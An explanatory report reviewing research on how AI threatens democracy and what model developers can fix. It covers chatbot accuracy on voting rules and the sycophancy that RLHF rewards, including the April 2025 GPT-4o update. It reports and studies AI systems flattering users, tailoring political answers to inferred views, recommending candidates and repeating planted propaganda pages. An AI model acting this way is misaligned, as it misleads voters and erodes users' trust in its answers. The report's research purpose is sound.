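# Which AI threats to democracy model developers can mitigate, and which they cannot

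## What are the threats, and who could act on each?

General-purpose AI models are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that can write, summarise, argue and carry out tasks on almost any subject. Citizens use them to read about politics and write to officials, campaigns use them to draft messages, and government agencies use them to sort files and answer the public. Researchers have linked this widespread use to many possible harms to democracy. Before the 2024 elections, the public worried mostly about faked recordings and false news. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that attention should now move to slower dangers, such as the concentration of wealth and power. These harms have different causes, so different people can act on them. The companies that build the models can reduce some of them, but others would continue even if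 every company did its best.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful definition of democracy as collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. This requires that people can put forward, dispute and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion (the social half), and that institutions register what people want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results (the political half). A country could lose much of either half and still hold its elections on schedule.

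### Government as a loop

Following political scientists of the 1960s, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat government as a loop of input, processing and feedback. For example, when a ministry proposes a limit on factory emissions, residents, firms and doctors write in, protest, sue or vote (input). Officials weigh these responses against the evidence and the law, and settle on a rule (processing). The ministry then publishes the rule and its reasons clearly enough that a firm can challenge it in court and a voter can hold the minister responsible for it (feedback). What people learn from this shapes their next input.

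Each stage can appear to work while the links between stages fail. If officials cannot tell which letters reflect real concern, the letters stop influencing the decision. People also cannot correct a mistake if they cannot follow the published reasons. The loop did not work well before AI either, since organised and wealthy groups have always got more of a hearing. The paper claims only that AI worsens these old weaknesses by changing how much effort it takes to participate and to check.

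### Seven threats, sorted three ways

The paper sets out seven threats to this loop:

- *Belief homogenization*: many people draft and think with a few similarly trained models, and the range of arguments in public debate narrows.
- *Belief reinforcement*: an assistant that stores what it learns about a user, and whose training rewards pleasing that user, confirms what the user already thinks. Views harden in private, where nobody else can answer them.
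- *Congested bureaucracy*: comments, appeals and complaints become so cheap to write that agencies receive more than their staff can read.
- *Epistemic flood*: plausible political text, audio and video cost almost nothing to make, while checking them stays slow. Corrections come too late to establish a common set of facts.
- *Unauditable authority*: agencies and companies decide with systems whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Citizens then cannot contest a decision, and regulators cannot investigate one.
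- *Normative centralization*: a government that buys a model also gets the values its developer built into it, and choices that belonged to elected officials pass to a company.
- *Power concentration*: AI takes over work for which states and firms once needed people. Citizens lose leverage, and whoever controls the models gains it.

The paper then sorts the threats by their relation to alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends, whether or not those intentions serve the public. Overloaded agencies, floods of content and power concentration persist however well developers align a model, because cost and scale cause them.

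Alignment methods themselves cause three of the threats: narrowed ideas, hardened beliefs and developers' values entering government. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. This pushes a model towards safe, uncontroversial answers and encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers also train written rules into their models, and these rules carry the developers' values.

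Better alignment research could ease the remaining threat, automated decisions that nobody can audit. The reasons a model prints for its answer may not match the computation that produced the answer, and research could make them match more closely. It would not help with the number of automated decisions, which may run to millions, or with the trade secrets and contracts that keep auditors out.

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), a draft dated a month earlier, listed six threats, not including power concentration, and held that such risks persist even if researchers fully solve alignment. The later version rightly retreats from that claim, because if a training method produces a threat, a different method can change it.

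The threats are sorted by cause, which does not determine who can fix them. Sycophancy and the developer's values in government both come from alignment methods. A developer can reduce sycophancy through training, but retraining cannot remove the developer's choices from a ministry's software, because the new values would also be the developer's choice. Developers also have some control over threats that persist under perfect alignment, because they can take other measures, such as closing an account.

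### What each actor controls

A model developer is the company or group that trains a general-purpose model and sets its default behaviour. Its levers, roughly in the order in which they come up, are these:

1. Training data: the text, images and sound from which the model learns.
2. Post-training: the training after the first large run on text, including RLHF, which shapes how the model answers and what it refuses.
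3. The model specification (some companies say "constitution"): the published document that sets out how the model should behave.
4. The form of release: the developer can keep the model on its own servers, or publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
5. Product features, such as web search or a memory of past conversations.
6. Filters that check requests and answers.
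7. Provenance data: information attached to or hidden in a file, such as a watermark, that shows AI made it.
8. Usage policies, which forbid certain uses, for instance impersonating a candidate.
9. Account monitoring, and bans for those who break the policies.

All of these are model-level interventions, meaning things a developer does to the model or to access to it. Fewer of them work once the developer releases the model's weights. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer's monitoring and bans don't reach them and they can switch off its filters. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites work finding that users can also remove safety training from such models relatively easily. Even if a developer keeps its model in-house, a user it blocks may get the same result from another model.

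Deployers are the organisations that put a model to use, such as a government agency, a platform or a campaign. They choose the model, write its instructions, and decide which records to keep and whether a person must approve the result. A platform also controls which posts people see, and an agency decides, within the law, how the public may contact it.

Governments and regulators can set binding rules for both developers and deployers, and they are also large customers. The European Union's AI Act counts harm to democratic processes among the "systemic risks" that general-purpose models could pose. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers on such risks and concluded that these risks rarely have a single source, which is one reason to expect that no single actor can remove them.

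Taiwan is an example of how a government can act without changing AI models. In 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures had spread on social media, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. They favoured making platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, labelling unsigned advertisements and slowing down services that did not comply. A law followed with support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed, but few measures in this field have been followed by a change of that size outside a laboratory.

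Civil society (campaign groups, watchdogs, researchers, the press) can expose abuses, sue and organise, but it can rarely force anyone to act. Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit, for example, helps activists find evidence of unlawful surveillance or digital attacks.

In *AI and Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, George and Klaus (2026) also consider who can act, grouping projects by who leads them: policymakers, politicians and campaigns, civil society, or technology firms. They find that policymakers and firms have the resources to act soonest and at the largest scale, but policymakers may lack technical skill, and firms may misread the politics and fail to check whether their tools worked. The paper mostly covers projects that put AI to democratic use, such as a California programme for gathering residents' views, so it is a better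 guide to who starts projects than to who can stop a given harm. Its warning about firms not checking their results still applies to most developer measures.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. For most of the 24 risks, they rated both developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies "highly" or "primarily" responsible. They rated members of the public among both the most exposed and the least responsible groups.

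These ratings do not show that developers can fix the problems. The survey's definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who has the means and who contributes to the harm, so a company may rate highly because it ought to act and contributes to the harm, even if it lacks the means to prevent it. Power concentration looks like such a case. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes, and 11% if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective steps. One of them called its dynamics "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". These estimates are opinions, and each expert had to imagine what the practical steps would be, so the size of the drop means little compared with how much of the risk remained.

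### What counts as evidence that a measure works

Developers usually report how a model behaves in tests. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) argued that such tests cannot establish on their own whether a system is safe. It proposed three layers of evaluation: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects the wider society. The same three layers are useful for judging remedies.

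Suppose a developer trains its model to correct false claims about how officials count votes. The measure affects outputs if the model now corrects these claims in tests. It affects use if people who talk to the model then believe the claims less or stop passing them on. It affects institutions if election offices then face fewer groundless challenges, or more of the losing side accepts the result. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle et al., 2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT marked some news items as false and others as verified. Participants were just as likely to believe and share the items marked false.

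In that study somebody looked for an effect on use and did not find one. Far more often nobody has looked. George and Klaus note that OpenAI's systems automatically rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of political candidates. The number is a count of refusals. How many of those users gave up, and how many went to another image generator, it cannot tell. So the effect of those refusals on use is unknown, which is different from a finding that they have none. (A finding of no effect needs care as well: a small study can easily miss a modest effect.)

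A measure is symbolic if it changes a policy or a test score but has no demonstrated effect on use or institutions, and there is little reason to expect one. A new filter with no field data may still be worth having if blocked users have no alternative, but it is close to symbolic if they can get the same help from three rival products within a minute.

### A faked voice and a million honest comments

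How much a developer can do varies from case to case. If someone asks a model to produce a politician's voice telling supporters to stay at home, much like the robocall that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, the harm is visible in the request. The developer can therefore train the model to refuse, filter for candidates' names, test how reliably the model refuses and ban the account. Whether fewer fakes reach voters depends on whether people who are refused switch to another tool.

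In the second case, a million people each ask a model to help them write to one agency about one proposed rule. Every letter is truthful, civil and within the usage policy. If an official needs two minutes per letter, reading them all takes about 33,000 hours, or more than eighteen people working full-time for a year. No single request is harmful enough to give the model a reason to refuse, and refusing would deny a citizen help with a proper act. Checking that every writer is a real person would not fully solve the problem, because officials have long taken a well-argued letter as a sign that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it, and they can no longer assume that.

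The developer can use monitoring to catch one customer generating all million letters through one account, but not a million separate users or someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. The rest of the problem falls to the agency and the legislature, which decide how people may comment and what the agency must do in response.

### Would good enough alignment prevent these harms?

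Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that better alignment would reduce some of these threats but would not replace working institutions. Others expect social harms to shrink along with technical ones as alignment improves, leaving less need to study institutions separately. The paper accepts a fair part of this view: less sycophantic training would weaken belief reinforcement, more faithful reasoning would help auditors, and refusals limit the crudest fakes. But even a perfectly aligned model would make it easy to flood a comment system, and it would not stop the displacement of workers, which reduces citizens' leverage. Working institutions are also needed to choose the aims of alignment and check that companies meet them.

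Großmann adds that a group of AI agents may behave badly even if each agent behaves well. In one experiment he cites, teams of AI agents built from safety-trained models met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that no such experiment began with agents known to be perfectly aligned, so the result supports his concern but doesn't prove it.

Aligned AI can also help the defenders, which is a better argument for optimism than the one the paper answers at most length. An agency can use AI to read the million letters that citizens can now write with little effort, and a minister can ask an honest system where a policy is heading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the slow loss of human influence to AI, adds that harms that build gradually leave time to understand them and respond, with powerful AI to help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues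 reply that software that sorts letters becomes a filter whose errors decide who gets heard. They also argue that institutions that once had decades to adapt may now have years, while the same trends weaken their ability to adapt at all. The disagreement is mainly about whether public bodies will adopt AI as fast as the people trying to influence them. Nobody has good data on that yet, and the answer may well differ between a national tax office and a county election board.

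The dispute is also partly about what "aligned" means. If an aligned model does what its developer intends, the million letters show that alignment is not enough to protect democracy. Alignment is enough almost by definition if an aligned model always acts for the public good, but such a model would have to decide when one more honest letter from a citizen would be too many. Few supporters of democracy would want a company's software to decide that.

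### A second map of the threats

Summerfield and colleagues' *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 review, groups AI's impacts by the part of democracy they affect. Epistemic impacts affect citizens' ability to make informed choices, material impacts affect democratic mechanisms such as elections, and foundational impacts affect principles such as accountability and equality. Most of the seven threats fit this scheme, but it differs from the list of seven in two useful ways.

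It pairs every danger with an opportunity. The 2024 version describes a trial in which a model suggested less hostile wording to American voters arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and people rated the conversations as better when they did. If a developer responded to every political risk by making its model refuse political subjects, it would lose that benefit.

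It also includes chatbots that give voters wrong information about how, where and when to vote, a danger the seven-threat list does not treat separately. The mistake occurs in the developer's own product, in a single answer that anyone can check against the official rules, so the developer can act on it more directly than on any of the seven.

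## Can developers make chatbots give voters accurate election information?

In early 2024, chatbots still answered voters' practical questions badly. That January, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between a news outlet and a research lab, had more than 40 election officials, journalists and other experts rate five leading models on 26 questions a voter might ask. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, the experts, working in teams and deciding by majority, rated half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, often because an answer could mislead someone about eligibility or a deadline. CBS News reported that answers from four of the five models stated that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before Election Day, although Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019.

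Developers have since released much better models and connected their chatbots to the web. By 2026 most answers were right, but some of the wrong ones could still keep a voter who trusted them from casting a valid ballot.

### What chatbots told voters in 2026

The most detailed test comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They wrote 15 practical questions for each of ten American states, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot. For each state they also wrote five leading questions that pushed a false or misleading claim, for instance about noncitizens voting without getting caught. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available.

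In English, 71% of the practical answers were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The researchers concluded that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead a voter because they were outdated or wrong. By the researchers' own coding rules, the share could be higher, because they marked another 16% as incomplete, meaning that a voter who followed the answer might still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected over something it left out.

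In Spanish, the share of answers that were accurate and complete dropped to 55%, and every model did worse than in English. Most of the drop came from answers that were right at their core but left out a deadline or a list of accepted documents. On the simple question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of Spanish answers were good enough, 35 percentage points below English. The law is the same in both languages, and the models cited a similar mix of sources in both, so closing this gap is mostly up to developers. GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points, so a much smaller gap is possible.

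The models were far better at rejecting false claims. They refuted the claim in 91% of the leading questions in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed it in only 1% and 2%. Most of the rest were hedged answers, mainly from Muse Spark and Gemini. Some hedging may have been reasonable. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina, where a real case had tainted a 2018 congressional race.

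ISD asked each question once, with no follow-up, so its test could not show whether a model changes its answers under pressure. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a test that did apply pressure, run by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Its researchers drew on the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers to question six chatbots, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. All six still declined to endorse the deniers' claims.

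The responses were less reliable on details. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said that half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Claude, for example, rightly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig a result, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

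New falsehoods are a harder test for chatbots than long-running claims about rigged machines and mail ballots, about which fact-checkers have published a great deal. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Meta AI gave one answer that was cautious but still misleading, attributing a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it and raising doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

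Unlike most such studies, NPR's also checked what voters would get without a chatbot. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results. Google objected that few people ask such questions and that some answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

### Why error rates range from 0% to 36%

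The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers in January and February 2026. However, Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026).

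Chatbots appeared to get much worse in three months largely because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. States United mostly asked basic questions, such as when the primary is, and marked an answer inaccurate only if official sites contradicted it. ISD also marked down omissions, and deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or litigation. The Brennan researchers counted broken links. The products also differed, because ISD and the 2024 experts mostly reached the models through their APIs, the connections that outside software uses, which may lack some of the public apps' safeguards.

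So the fall from 50% inaccurate in 2024 to 12% outdated or wrong in 2026 is not a measured trend. Even the two States United rounds don't match exactly, since the first covered three questions in six states and the second covered more questions in three states. Still, easier questions are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

An answer can also be free of errors but of little use. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of all answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. When voters asked for their nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the site in 88.2% of answers and Google's summaries in 100%, because the chatbot could not know the address and had to send them to the official lookup tool. Developers could make chatbots refer voters to the official site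 by default for every question about voting procedure.

In February, in the middle of the second round, Google began replacing many of its written election summaries with bare lists of links. States United then recorded no recommendations of official sites, though the lists still included some state government pages. A developer's change to its product had altered the help voters got, without any change in the law or action by officials.

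### How an answer goes wrong

Suppose election staff cannot match the signature on an Arizona voter's mail ballot, and she asks a chatbot how long she has to fix the problem. The developer trained the model on text gathered up to a cut-off date, and much of what it learned about Arizona may come from earlier elections, when the deadline was five business days after Election Day. For 2026 the law gave her five calendar days, so her deadline was Sunday 8 November instead of Tuesday 10 November.

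A model that does not search the web can answer only from what it learned in training. In the ISD test, only a third of the practical answers that cited no sources were complete. The model itself usually decides whether to search, but developers can train it to search more often.

If a chatbot does search the web, some of the pages it retrieves may be current, but county leaflets, news reports and PDFs from earlier elections may still be online and may rank higher. The model then writes an answer from these pages and from what it learned in training. It can still give the old rule, leave out a condition, or present something that usually happens as certain. In the ISD test, every model except Gemini gave the old Arizona deadline in at least one language, and a voter who believed it could have turned up two days late.

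Chatbots make more mistakes about local rules because there are fewer pages about them, they change between elections, and they have many exceptions. Utah, for instance, asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, which a voter who didn't know the rule might ask, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained that a ballot could count without it.

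De la Fuente and colleagues suggest using the differences between models to judge whether the developer or whoever publishes the rules is responsible for these errors. In Arizona no model got more than 70% of answers right and the scores were close together, which they attribute to a shared lack of current, easily found information. In Ohio the scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so better models clearly helped. Their explanation for Arizona is only partly convincing, because Gemini avoided the old signature deadline, which suggests that the current rule was available.

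The choice of sources did not guarantee accuracy either. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed widely in how often they cited government sites, which made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Cost was a better guide. GPT-5.5's answers cost about 17.5 cents each and DeepSeek's under 2 cents, and among the five models whose costs ISD could record, cheaper models gave less complete answers. Developers can therefore improve accuracy somewhat by spending more per answer, if they are willing to do so for people who use the product for free.

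### How planted pages reach an answer

Web search makes answers more current, but it also lets chatbots draw on anything just published, including falsehoods. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that by the next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, and that AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it.

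Researchers call this kind of gap a data void. In the first hours after a new claim appears, the only pages that match a question about it may be the ones spreading it, because no journalist has yet published a correction. This can happen even if the group spreading the claim wasn't targeting chatbots. But an elections analyst told CyberScoop (*AI is getting better at election facts*, 2026) that campaigns and information operations now structure their material so that AI models will pick it up when they search.

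A developer can make its model check whether a cited page supports the claim, give less weight to known propaganda sites, and warn users when a story relies on a single weak source. It can also block an answer after a complaint. After NPR told Microsoft which Bing searches had produced bad summaries, those searches stopped producing any summary. Blocking fixes only one question at a time, after people have already seen the answer. A model also can't retrieve a rebuttal that nobody has written, so a fast answer about a new accusation depends partly on newsrooms and fact-checkers.

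### What developers and officials each did for the midterms

By 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), answers also link to official sources, and live vote counts for the United States and Brazil come from the Associated Press. The connection addresses the Arizona problem, since ChatGPT no longer has to pick out the current rule from among old web pages. But ISD finished testing in June, so its figures cannot show whether the connection worked.

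Anthropic mainly chose to send voters elsewhere. When users of its website ask about registration or polling places, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, and the company planned a similar banner for Brazil. A banner helps even when the answer below it is wrong, if people click on it. Anthropic also tested whether its models searched the web when asked about the midterms. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time, and concludes that the company consistently routes users to current information. Two months later, ISD tested the same model through the API, where the banner does not appear. The model gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of ISD's practical questions in English, which suggests that getting a model to search is easier than getting it to answer well.

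Other developers did less or acted later. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found no clear election policy at xAI and no stated safeguards for Meta's chatbot. Perplexity, an AI search company, had built an election information hub for 2024, but it was no longer active. All these measures are voluntary. Companies tend to prepare them for big national elections, but primaries and school board elections also have voting rules and deadlines.

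The rest depends on election offices, which need to publish rule changes promptly, take down or label old pages, keep documents readable by search software, and report errors to developers. For candidate lists, developers need a current feed from the offices where candidates file. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the Brennan test led to federal pages that the Trump administration had removed. Norden also worried about what happens if formerly trusted agencies start publishing false information about elections. A developer's model trained to rely on official sources would then spread that false information.

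### Recommending candidates in Brazil

Developers can fix some failures without fresh data. Before Brazil's 2026 elections, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave users false or misleading information and recommended candidates, which Brazilian electoral law prohibits. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* reports this finding in a short incident database entry, which establishes that the chatbots did this but not how often. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports similar recommendations in the United States shortly before the midterms.

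Developers have more control over whether a chatbot recommends a candidate than over whether it gets Arizona's deadlines right. Refusing to recommend one doesn't require up-to-date information about election rules, and developers can train a model to refuse, filter out recommendations and test the model in Portuguese before an election. Brazil's law gives companies a reason to do this even if users would prefer a recommendation. Because the law applies to all of them, none loses users to a less scrupulous rival. Someone still has to test the products and enforce the law.

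### From better answers to votes

All of this evidence is about chatbots' answers, and it is much less clear whether better answers change what voters do. The best evidence on that question comes from a specialised tool. During the 2024 election cycle, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and tested it in an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide became more likely to say they would vote than those who used their preferred source of information, and chose candidates closer to their own policy views.

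This evidence is encouraging about use but weak about turnout, because people often say they will vote and then don't. It also comes from a guide tied to one checked source, which is more like OpenAI's Democracy Works connection than a chatbot searching the open web. The same researchers cite surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, enough that a wrong deadline could matter in a close race. Testing this would require comparing missed deadlines and rejected ballots among voters who relied on a chatbot and similar voters who did not.

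## Can developers stop chatbots from telling users what they already believe?

The chatbots in the Brennan Center's test did not go along with well-known election myths. But most political questions have no official answer, and a chatbot's reply to these depends much more on who seems to be asking.

Developers have real control over this tendency, called sycophancy, because their own training methods strengthen it. How much harm it does is less clear. Short conversations with ordinary chatbots have not made people's political views measurably more extreme, but nobody has yet tracked users over months of talking to an assistant that remembers their opinions.

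### How training rewards agreement

In the first step of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. In the second step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Suppose a user asks why climate scientists keep lying. One answer accepts the premise, and another explains that it is false. Some raters will prefer the first, because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's belief. If enough do, the reward model scores agreement above correction, and the second step makes the chatbot agree more often.

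Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let x be a prompt that implies a false belief, y an answer, and p₀(y | x) the probability of that answer before the second step. Let r(x, y) be the answer's score and β the strength of the training. If the training works perfectly, the new probability is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

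where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. The share of agreeing answers changes by

E[A] − E₀[A] = Cov₀(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

where E₀ and E are averages before and after training, and Cov₀ is the covariance among the model's original answers. If the training is light (β is small), the right-hand side is positive when

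E₀[r | A = 1] > E₀[r | A = 0]

Training makes a chatbot agree with users more often if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

How often a model agrees with users after training also depends on how often it agreed before. Suppose β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. A model that agreed half the time before training will then agree 73% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will still agree less than 3% of the time. This may partly explain why chatbots rarely endorse famous election myths but defer to users on less settled questions.

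Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess to factual questions and having the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those prompts but fell on the others, so selecting by score reduced sycophancy on most of the questions. Over the full set of prompts, however, a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' errors more often than the same kind of model without that training.

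They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that this is the smallest change to the training that stops sycophancy from growing, but they have not tested whether the model keeps the other benefits of RLHF. The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. "Taxes are too high" is an opinion, and a chatbot penalised for agreeing with it would learn to argue with everyone who said so. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect tradeoffs of this kind rather than simple fixes. For opinions, a more workable aim is for the chatbot to give everyone the same facts and arguments.

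### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally showed how quickly a developer can change a chatbot's sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The model powered ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a follow-up post, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to OpenAI's statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

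Users noticed within days. When a journalist at Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on an outline, the chatbot called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company had no targeted test for excessive friendliness and released the update because of good test results, although some experts had raised concerns about the chatbot's style. The Decoder also reports that by 29 April OpenAI had withdrawn the update for free users and was withdrawing it for paying users.

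OpenAI's GPT-4o update and its rollback are an informative but crude natural experiment. The same people used the same product before, during and after the change, so training choices clearly caused the difference in sycophancy. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, and nobody measured whether users' political views changed. The rollback also only restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, which was itself somewhat sycophantic.

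It did not remove the incentive either. *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays the newspaper's report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the model. The company overruled the team because tests showed that users kept coming back. Thumbs-up ratings have a further weakness, which is that the person who wrote the prompt always grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces the most sycophancy under this condition, since people who hold a misconception will tend to reward answers that agree with it.

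### Same question, different asker

Researchers can easily measure political sycophancy by asking a model the same question and varying what the user says about themselves. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 highly partisan survey questions. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this share fell to between 14 and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93%, probably because it was already high.

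People seldom give chatbots multiple-choice surveys, so Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models for short commentaries on 450 invented news events. If the user had stated an opinion, the share of commentaries that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28%. If the prompt contained only a description of the user's political group, it rose to 20%. The second case is harder for users to spot, because they have not asked for agreement with anything. It also needs its own test. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models that stated opinions moved most and group labels moved least, while Kimi K2.5 followed the labels closely and moved against the opinions. (Other AI models did the scoring, and on a sample their ratings matched human ones only moderately well.)

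A chatbot with memory can tailor its answers to a user's views without the user restating them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks, comparing answers that drew on each student's history with answers that did not. On personal advice, a stored user profile raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. On political topics, explanations matched the students' views more closely only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them correctly for 71% of the students and Claude for 45%.

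Sycophancy also depends on how a developer builds the chatbot's memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds that memory systems cause more sycophancy than giving the model the old conversations, and traces much of the increase to the step that condenses conversations into notes. A developer could keep political opinions out of those notes, or stop the model from using them where they do not belong. *PersistBench* (2026) defines a failure that developers can test for, in which a stored political stance changes an answer that should have been neutral and factual.

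### Do agreeable chatbots harden opinions?

The most direct political evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. According to Iyer's summary in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), a chatbot instructed to validate the user made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while one that challenged the user made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

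The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. One-sided facts made people more extreme, whereas validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Developers could therefore keep a friendly tone and correct the selection of facts. But participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users are unlikely to report the problem.

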